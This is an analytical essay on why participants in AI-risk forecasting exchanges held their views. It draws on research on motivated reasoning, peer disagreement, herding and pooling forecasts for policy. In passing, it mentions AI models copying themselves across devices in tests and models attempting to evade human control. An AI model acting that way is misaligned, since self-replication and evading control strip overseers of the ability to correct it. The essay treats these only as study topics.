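Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move skeptics where theory had not. Nine of the 11 skeptics said they would raise their forecasts if METR reported the finding described in the leading crux. The organizers also asked about a language model that would never describe violence, with robust theoretical reasoning to support this. That news would have lowered the median concerned participant's forecast to 8% but left the median skeptic's at 0.1%. Several concerned participants said the theoretical part was what mattered to them.

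However, a demonstration of instrumental convergence, which is central to the theory the skeptics distrusted, would have raised their median forecast only from 0.10% to 0.15%. Six of the ten who answered that question would not have changed their forecasts. Two AI-caused disasters with a rising death toll would have raised the median to 1.3%, but the skeptics gave that a 0.25% chance. James, a skeptic, explained that people respond to a harmful AI much as an immune system responds to an infection, so one bad event wouldn't be enough to raise his forecast.

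The skeptics' predictions are about how people would react, and concerned participants had predicted their own reactions to policy news poorly. AI models have now copied themselves across devices in simplified tests, so the organizers could check the skeptics' predictions by asking the same 11 people for new forecasts.

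## Identity, community membership and motivated reasoning

Participants in both exchanges gave reasons for keeping their forecasts, but people don't always know why they hold a belief. An estimate of AI risk may partly mark which community someone belongs to, so that giving it up would put them at odds with friends and colleagues. Psychologists use the term "identity-protective cognition" for the habit of weighing evidence so as to keep beliefs that mark membership of a valued group.

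Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that motivated reasoning can make sense for the individual. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so being wrong does her no harm. But if she disagrees about it with everyone she knows, she could lose their trust and even her livelihood. The researchers also think facts seldom become symbols of group loyalty. Americans don't split into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

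### Skin cream and gun bans

To test the idea, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults word problems that measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then saw a table of results from a fictional study and chose which of two conclusions it supported.

Some participants in the study saw data about a cream for skin rashes. Suppose that 220 patients who use the cream get better and 80 get worse, while 100 patients who don't use it get better and 20 get worse. (These numbers are invented, but the real table was misleading in the same way.) The patients without the cream do better, since 83% of them improve, compared with 73% of those who use it. But most people notice that 220 is more than 80, or more than 100, and conclude that the cream works.

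Other people saw the same table relabeled to show whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and in cities that had not. The researchers swapped the column headings at random, so for some people the correct answer was that the ban was associated with less crime, and for others with more.

Overall, 59% of people chose the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, more numerate people did better and political views made no difference. Among the top tenth in numeracy, 75% got the skin cream problem right but only 57% got the gun ban problem right. Among people who had solved seven numeracy problems, those whose politics fitted the correct answer about guns were an estimated 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics fitted the wrong answer. Among people who had solved only three, the estimated difference was 25 points.

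Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively. If a numerate liberal's first glance suggests that the ban increased crime, she keeps looking until she finds her mistake, but if it suggests that the ban worked, she stops. The evidence that skill makes the problem worse was never strong, since the 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points. If skill does make it worse, that would be bad news for exchanges on AI risk, whose organizers recruited people for their analytical ability.

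### What survived replication

The finding that numeracy increases politically motivated reasoning has mostly failed to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent team that reproduced it (in Australia), six that did not, and three with mixed results. One of the six was Ballarini and Sloman (2017), who found in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* that politics affected people's answers but numeracy did not increase the effect. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's own research group, published a guest post questioning whether their study was a convincing replication. Another of the six was *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, in which 1,114 people read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well.

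Kahan and his colleagues replied that such studies used small samples that did not represent the American public. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore surveyed 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They used the original numbers and five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped people by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the effect of politics was 19 points in the less numerate half and only 2 points in the more numerate half. That is the opposite of the original result, although the difference between the halves could be due to chance. So politics seems to have a modest effect on how people read evidence, and there is little reason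 to think that clever people are especially prone to it.

### Disagreement about evidence without a motive

The main objection to this line of research is that prior beliefs can produce the same pattern without any group loyalty. Suppose two people read a report that gun bans reduce crime. One was 90% sure that they do, and the other was 90% sure that they don't. Both think there is a 70% chance that the source is reliable and reports the truth, and a 30% chance that its report is no more informative than a coin toss. After reading the report, the believer should be 81% sure that the source is reliable, and the doubter only 32% sure. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but to an observer they look like partisans who judge the report by whether it supports their side.

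Kahan asked participants only what the table showed, which shouldn't depend on their beliefs about guns. But prior beliefs could affect how carefully people check their answers, just as someone using a calculator re-enters the numbers only when the total is surprising.

*Reasoning about climate change* describes work in which the link between analytical skill and partisan bias disappeared once researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. It argues that such a link is not positive evidence of a political motive. But if loyalty shaped someone's beliefs years ago, adjusting for those beliefs removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for, so the test can miss a motive.

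Some effects remain after the adjustment. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, the effect of politics fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. *The Heart Trumps the Head* examined beliefs about the 2016 US presidential election and found that people took in news more readily when it favored the result they wanted, regardless of what they had expected beforehand.

Hardly anyone wants AI to destroy humanity, so a bias toward welcome news should lower everyone's forecasts of that outcome. In 2023, the concerned participants who changed their forecasts all lowered them, and half of those cited encouraging news about policy. This is consistent with such a bias, although the news may have justified the change. A wish to have been right all along would instead discourage concerned participants from lowering their forecasts.

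### Political rivals test each other's theories

If strong commitments made people unable to respond to evidence, political extremists should barely update. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies with 6,181 Americans. The team included psychologists who had published evidence for each of three rival views: that conservatives are more rigid, that left and right are equally rigid, and that people at both extremes are more rigid than those in the middle. Philip Tetlock, who also worked on both AI exchanges, was among them. The rivals listed 44 ways to measure rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

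Bowes and colleagues asked participants to rate the accuracy of political statements, such as the claim that the US economy performs better under Democratic presidents, from 0 to 100. Participants then read a supporting finding attributed to a university and rated the statement again. Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% of people moved toward the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7. Someone two standard deviations more extreme than average would have moved about 3 points less, or roughly 15%. The researchers concluded that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and belief updating are probably unwarranted.

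Some people may have changed their ratings to be agreeable, since they gave both in the same survey. The evidence was also probably new to most of them, whereas many people in the AI exchanges had heard the other side's arguments before. Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that strong commitment alone stops people from updating.

### Looking for confirmation when nobody will check

Karger and colleagues proposed a motive for the small updates in the AI tournament that doesn't depend on group membership. In their 2025 article, they write that so little change in views after four months of discussion would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far off.

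A forecaster who will be scored next year has reason to look for evidence against her forecast, because ignoring that evidence will make her look bad. Nobody can score her forecast for 2100 during her career, so she can stop reading once she finds support for her opinion.

The weighted average that described reciprocal scoring can also describe this temptation. Let $b$ be the probability that a forecaster's evidence supports and $g$ the one that she or her friends would find comfortable. If $a$ is how much she cares about accuracy and $s$ is how much she cares about comfort, she reports

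$$f = \frac{ab + sg}{a+s}$$

Suppose $b$ is 3% and $g$ is 20%. If she cares nine times as much about accuracy as about comfort, she reports 4.7%. If a distant deadline makes her care equally about both, she reports 11.5%.

As evidence, Karger and colleagues cite the strongest believers in AI risk. Their forecasts were especially extreme only for the long run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

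Even if these people didn't simply expect the danger to arrive late, it isn't clear that their moderate short-run forecasts reflected greater care. On the four AI benchmarks that have resolved, both experts and superforecasters gave too little probability to what happened, so bolder forecasts would have scored better. The explanation should also apply to both sides, since a superforecaster who gives 0.1% is as safe from embarrassment as an AI researcher who gives 25%.

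The overestimation could reflect whom people know. If most of a researcher's colleagues put the risk above 10%, she will guess too high when asked what a wider group believes, even if she never sought confirmation. The organizers asked participants whether they had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, so they could check whether attendees' guesses were further off.

### Watching one's own side

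Rosenberg and colleagues found more direct evidence that communities matter. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. These peers were five named alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the skeptics.

Each group planned to pay little attention to the other's authorities. At the median, the concerned participants would divide their odds of catastrophe by about five if three of the five researchers halved their risk estimates, while the skeptics wouldn't change theirs. If the median superforecaster put AI extinction at 5% or more, the skeptics would multiply their odds by about ten and the concerned participants by about 1.2.

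People may change their estimates when their peers do because they want to agree with those whose respect they value. Alternatively, they may treat a peer's change as evidence. An alignment researcher would be among the first to learn that AI systems had become easier to control, and if superforecasters, who have a reputation for low estimates, suddenly gave 5%, something remarkable must have happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely but leave the question for future research.

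The lookout reading can also explain why each camp would ignore the other's authorities. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% might think superforecasters who put it at 5% were only starting to catch up with what she already knew. A skeptic could think the same about alignment researchers who became less worried.

An experiment could help separate the two readings. The organizers would tell skeptics that a panel of forecasters had raised its estimate of AI extinction to 5%. Half of the skeptics, chosen at random, would be told that the panelists were fellow superforecasters, and the other half would be told that they were strangers with equally good records. If skeptics care only about the panel's accuracy, both halves should raise their forecasts by the same amount.

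### Joining a community and staying in it

People in a community may share a belief because it led them to join (selection) or because the community maintains it (influence). Selection alone can produce a large difference between a community and the wider field. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried about the technology. If 30% of the worried researchers and 2% of the others join an AI safety group, the group will have 48 members, of whom 30 (63%) are very worried, compared with 10% of the whole field.

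Selection explains why the two camps started far apart, but doesn't readily explain why they stayed far apart. It could do so only if whatever drew people in also made them hard to persuade, which is plausible for people who joined after hearing the usual objections and finding them weak. Influence could explain both the starting gap and why neither camp moved much.

The organizers found the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider Effective Altruism community, so the 2023 data can't be used to separate concern about AI from membership in that community. Because the organizers wanted people who could present the worried view well, the group's opinions are weak evidence of how belonging to the community affects someone. If Kahan is right about why people hold on to their beliefs, recruiting this way also brought together people with an unusual amount to lose by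 dissenting. Some of them worked on AI safety, a field that Open Philanthropy helps to fund, and their friends and future employers probably cared about the subject too.

Yet the group's final forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%, about a fiftyfold difference in odds, so the community didn't impose a number. It may impose something looser, such as the view that the danger is serious. Forecasters can also easily lower their forecasts without contradicting their friends by crediting better policy, because that leaves their friends' theory of the danger intact.

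A community can also influence people by keeping them away from good opponents. McCluskey's long immersion in LessWrong, for example, left him unprepared for skeptics. But the 2023 participants spent eight weeks with capable opponents and still disagreed, so isolation can't be the main reason for their disagreement.

People's estimates of different risks are correlated. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this might come from a general outlook, but it could also come from a shared community, since Effective Altruists worry about pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

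The best evidence would come from following people over time. LEAP could ask its panelists each year which groups they belong to. If people's estimates of AI risk rise before they join a community worried about it and then stay level, that would suggest selection, meaning that people join because they are already worried. If the estimates rise after they join, the community's influence becomes a more likely explanation, although new members also read more about the subject, which could raise their estimates too.

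### The skeptics' community

Superforecasters also have a community, and their reputations in it depend on not getting carried away. One who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance may look gullible to colleagues after 30 uneventful years, while one who says 0.1% and turns out to be wrong will probably face no criticism, because the catastrophe would have killed those colleagues. Superforecasters who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to give low probabilities that is unrelated to the evidence about AI.

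Forecasters' habits could have a similar effect if they apply lessons from short-run questions to one where those lessons don't hold. But superforecasters on LEAP's panel revised their forecasts upward, which suggests that these habits aren't rigid.

Forecasting skill alone does not seem to lead to low estimates of AI risk. A discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave far higher estimates than the tournament's 88 superforecasters. One contributor listed reasons to prefer the tournament's figures, including its larger sample and its rewards for accurately predicting others' forecasts. The two groups also answered somewhat different questions. Several Samotsvety members have ties to Effective Altruism, and the gap may reflect their community or the time they have spent studying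 AI more than their skill.

At least one of the 2023 skeptics, Blake, was uncomfortable with the role the organizers had assigned. Blake was only "technically" in the skeptical camp, and put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because skeptics like Blake could be concerned about the risk too. Someone defending a skeptical identity would presumably have been happier to be placed in that camp.

### An experiment on AI risk

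Most of the evidence that loyalty changes how people interpret facts comes from American party politics, and no study has shown the same effect for AI risk. The evidence on AI consists of differences between communities and of patterns that can be explained without motivated reasoning, such as the attention each camp pays to its own peers. In 2022, AI risk may not have triggered identity-protective thinking, at least among superforecasters, many of whom had given it little thought. Such thinking is more plausible among people who have built careers or friendships around the danger. Even for them, an effect of 8 or 9 points on how people read a table would account for only a small part of a disagreement as large as the one in 2023.

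Researchers could adapt Kahan's task to find out. The table would show whether models' attempts to evade human control had become more or less frequent at AI companies that had built much larger models and at companies that had not. Researchers would swap the headings at random, so that the correct answer was alarming for half of the participants and reassuring for the rest. Participants would first say what they expected such a study to find, and would also solve the skin cream problem for comparison. With one AI table per person, detecting an effect as large as the one Stagnaro and colleagues found would take about 900 people. That is more than three times the number of experts and superforecasters who answered LEAP's repeated question, so each participant would probably have to read several tables.

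## Whether holding firm is a failure or a protection against herding

Suppose a skeptic in the 2023 collaboration had learned only that 11 thoughtful people put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 20%, not their reasons. Philosophers disagree about how much that alone should change someone's estimate, and their answers affect whether the small changes in the AI studies were a fault. Aumann's theorem doesn't settle the question, because it covers ideal reasoners who share a prior, while the philosophers are writing about fallible people who may not share one.

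### Moving toward an equal, or staying put

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends the conciliatory view that when people disagree with someone who is as likely as they are to be right, whom philosophers call an epistemic peer, they should move substantially toward that person's opinion. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. They have often done this before, and each has been right about half the time when they disagreed. Christensen argues that each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. He thinks two meteorologists with equally good records, who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, should also move toward each other.

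The best argument that holding firm is a failure may come from Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Two friends who think they are equally good judges watch a long series of horse races without learning the results. If one of them could be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements she could be almost certain that she had been right more often. She would have concluded that she is the better judge just from the fact that they disagreed, which is absurd. Elga concludes that she should give her friend's judgment the same weight as her own.

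Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving both people's opinions equal weight leaves out the evidence. Suppose two people study the same facts, which make a claim quite unlikely. One correctly puts it at 20%, and the other misjudges the facts and says 80%. Under equal weighting, both should move to 50%, whatever the facts were. If the evidence supports 30% but they arrive at 70% and 90%, equal weighting makes 80% the reasonable opinion for both.

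Philosophers call it steadfast to keep your view when your reasoning was sound. But bad reasoning often feels the same as good reasoning, so both AI camps would conclude that they were entitled to keep their views. Kelly accepts much of this. In his example, a mathematician correctly proves a conjecture and shows the proof to colleagues, who each independently call it unsound. She should still become less confident, because people sometimes misjudge their own reasoning. If the whole profession's opinion should move her, one colleague's should move her a little. Kelly thinks people should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that others read it differently. On that view, the person at 20% should rise somewhat, and the person at 80% should fall much further.

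Kelly also suspects that some evidence allows a range of reasonable opinions, and that two people within the range needn't move at all, though the opinions in his example differ only slightly. Justin (2025) points out in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that people with different priors can both be rational, but can't both be as accurate as the evidence allows. Christensen shows why this matters when somebody has to act, using two doctors who agree on the facts about a dying patient but weigh them differently. One gives a 65% chance to the diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. It would be wrong for the first doctor to order the treatment while admitting that the colleague's opinion is just as well supported.

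(The conciliatory view also has an awkward consequence for itself. Many philosophers reject it, so, as Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, observes, anyone who believes it seems obliged to believe it less.)

### Whether the two AI camps are peers

If we all gave equal weight to every clever person who disagreed with us, we might have to suspend judgment about almost everything controversial. Elga replies that we rarely count such people as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and what rights are. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to get such questions wrong.

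The AI camps look a lot like Ann and Beth. They disagree about how fast technology spreads, how far to trust theory, and whether the fate of displaced species is a good comparison, so on Elga's reply each could decline to treat the other as a peer. But Elga's own argument seems to count against this reply if nobody has checked who is right about these related questions, because Ann then has no better evidence against Beth than the friend at the races had.

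A few of the related questions on which the camps disagreed now have answers. In the tournament, experts scored better on AI progress and superforecasters on climate technology. These scores make the two groups look like near-peers with different strengths, which suggests that each should have updated more than slightly toward the other.

The skeptics' final median was 0.12%. Someone with that estimate can coherently give at most a 0.6% chance to 20% being the right estimate, so any allowance the skeptics made for disagreement must have been tiny.

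### What a crowd loses when its members converge

Moving toward other people can improve a person's own forecast without improving the group's. If $x_i$ is each person's estimate, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $n$ estimates and $t$ is the truth, then

$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the crowd's mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If $x_i$ is an individual forecast, $\bar{x}$ the mean forecast and $t$ the true value, this follows from writing each error $x_i - t$ as $(x_i-\bar{x}) + (\bar{x}-t)$, then squaring and averaging. The cross terms sum to zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

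Suppose Carla, Dev and Erin guess how many of 100 new AI products will still be on sale in five years, and the answer turns out to be 40.

| What happens | Carla, Dev, Erin | Average | Average individual error | Spread | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They work alone | 20, 50, 80 | 50 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| Each moves halfway to the average | 35, 50, 65 | 50 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Erin learns of a mistake and corrects it | 20, 50, 50 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
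| The others adopt Erin's guess | 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |

When everyone moves halfway toward the group average, the individuals become more accurate on average but the crowd doesn't, and an outsider might trust them more because they agree more closely. An argument that corrects Erin's mistake helps the crowd a great deal. The identity doesn't make disagreement valuable in itself, since a wild guess widens the spread but also raises the average individual error.

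Herding does the most damage when people answer in turn. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described information cascades, in which sensible people can end up ignoring what they know. Suppose forecasters answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three, and sees the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. If the first two forecasters say yes, a third whose clue points to no is outnumbered and reasonably says yes too. Her answer reveals nothing about her clue, so the fourth is in the same position, and everyone from then on says yes.

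If people answer in turn and each person's own evidence is right two times in three, the first two are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. In either case, everyone after them follows their answer. Otherwise their answers cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. So one cascade in five is wrong, however many people join the line. If 101 people answered without seeing one another's answers, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* reaches the conclusion in its title about this kind of setting.

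Participants in both AI exchanges gave a forecast before the discussions began, so the organizers would still have had a record of their independent views even if everyone had herded afterwards.

### Experiments on both sides

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. Each student made five estimates of each of six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Between estimates, students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest. The researchers paid for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

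In an experiment with students, seeing other people's estimates greatly narrowed the spread of opinions without significantly reducing the group's error. It also left the true answer closer to the edge of the group's range and made the students more confident. They saw only the numbers, though, not the reasons behind them.

Influence helps if the people who are furthest off move the most. If Erin moves two-thirds of the way to the average, Carla a third of the way and Dev not at all, their average falls from 50 to about 47, closer to the true figure of 40. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) includes an experiment, published in 2017, in which people answered questions such as how many gumballs were in a jar, saw others' answers and revised their own. A control group revised without seeing anyone's answers. The group's average became more accurate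 when everyone was connected to the same number of people. When a few people had far more influence than the rest, the result depended on whether those people were right.

These findings are less contradictory than they look. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on how concentrated that influence is, in combination with how the initial estimates are distributed. In the tournament, the superforecasters outnumbered the AI experts and could pull the average for that reason alone, which may have happened when the experts lowered their forecasts of AI training costs.

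Forecasters who exchange reasons as well as numbers seem to do better. In the Good Judgment Project, where Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first superforecasters, people working in online teams forecast more accurately than people working alone. Most of their questions resolved within a year or so, which let team members learn whose arguments deserved trust, but forecasters can't learn that from questions about extinction.

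### Deliberation among AI forecasters

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tried something similar with three leading models of the time: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Groups of three forecast 202 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were known by the time of the analysis. Each model forecast alone, then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them before forecasting again. Some groups had one copy of each model and others had three copies of the same model. The researchers also varied whether group members received the same background information or different pieces of it.

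They scored the group's median forecast by log loss, the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Alone | After deliberation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
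| Copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Different models improved by about 4% after reading one another's reasoning, while copies of one model didn't improve and may have become slightly worse. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies tend to share the same errors, so they get no outside perspective from one another. The evidence is thin because only one of the four results is statistically significant, and that one would narrowly miss the usual threshold with an adjustment for running four tests.

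The extra information didn't make the models more accurate even when they worked alone, so pooling facts probably wasn't what helped. The different models may have gained from seeing how others interpreted the same material. Schneider and Schramm cite studies of human experts in which discussion also helped, even though everyone had the same background reading. This suggests that an AI risk exchange could be useful even if neither side had new facts.

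### Acting before the two sides agree

A government may have to decide on AI policy while the skeptics are at 0.12% and the concerned group is at 20%. The simple average is 10.06%. The geometric mean of the odds is much lower:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0012}{0.9988}\times\frac{0.20}{0.80}} \approx 0.0173$$

Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of about 1.7%. To see what the difference is worth, suppose the government values the loss from a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, roughly ten years of world output, and is considering a program that would cut the risk by a tenth.

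| Estimate of the risk | Probability | Value of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.12% | $0.12 trillion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | $1.7 trillion |
| Simple average | 10% | $10 trillion |
| Concerned group | 20% | $20 trillion |

A $5 trillion program is well worth its cost under one method of combining the forecasts and a waste of money under the other. Because the disagreement is unresolved, the decision depends on which method is used.

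The simple average suits an official who thinks one camp is right but can't tell which, while the geometric mean suits one who thinks both camps are making noisy estimates of the same thing, with errors that multiply the odds up or down. The Zurich experiment gives some support to geometric means when people's guesses differ by orders of magnitude. When students guessed the number of murders, their simple average was 838 and their geometric mean was 174, against a true figure of 198. But the geometric mean was too low on all six questions, and a single tiny estimate can pull it far down. Combining 20% with one skeptic's opening forecast of one in a hundred million gives about 0.005%.

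Counting how many people hold each view doesn't solve the problem because, as Kelly warns, "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". If the errors of the 11 concerned participants had a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts would reduce error only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent ones. The skeptics have the same problem, since most of them belong to the small community of superforecasters.

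A pooled forecast also does little good if any one party can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* models several well-meaning people who each estimate a project's value, with random error, and go ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project's harm equals the typical size of those errors, each person would mistakenly go ahead about 16% of the time, and with four people there is a 50% chance that at least one does. If the people are AI companies deciding whether to release a risky system, the most optimistic company decides for everyone. The proposed remedy is for each party to become less willing to act alone. Parties can do this without changing their forecasts, so they can keep independent opinions and still act cautiously as a group.

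### Telling independence from stubbornness

A forecaster who holds firm is useful to a crowd if she updates on good arguments but not on other people's opinions alone. A stubborn forecaster updates on neither, and one who is herding updates mostly on opinions. We can't distinguish these cases from the final forecasts alone, or from the Delphi study, because its experts saw their peers' ratings and reasons together.

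An experiment could show some forecasters only the other side's median, others a sound argument with no number attached, and others an argument with a planted error, such as multiplying the probabilities of dependent steps as if they were independent. The organizers would need arguments whose quality isn't in dispute, so they could use points that both sides accept once they notice them, like the consistency rule that led one skeptic to raise a forecast tenfold.

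The organizers could also ask each participant for two estimates of the risk, one based only on their own reading of the arguments and one that takes other people's views into account. A government could pool the first set, which would preserve the independence of the estimates, while each person used the second in their own decisions. If a skeptic gave 0.1% for both after 80 hours with capable opponents, she would be giving their judgment essentially no weight. Christensen would call that a mistake, and Kelly could defend it only if the evidence could reasonably support both 0.1% and 20%.
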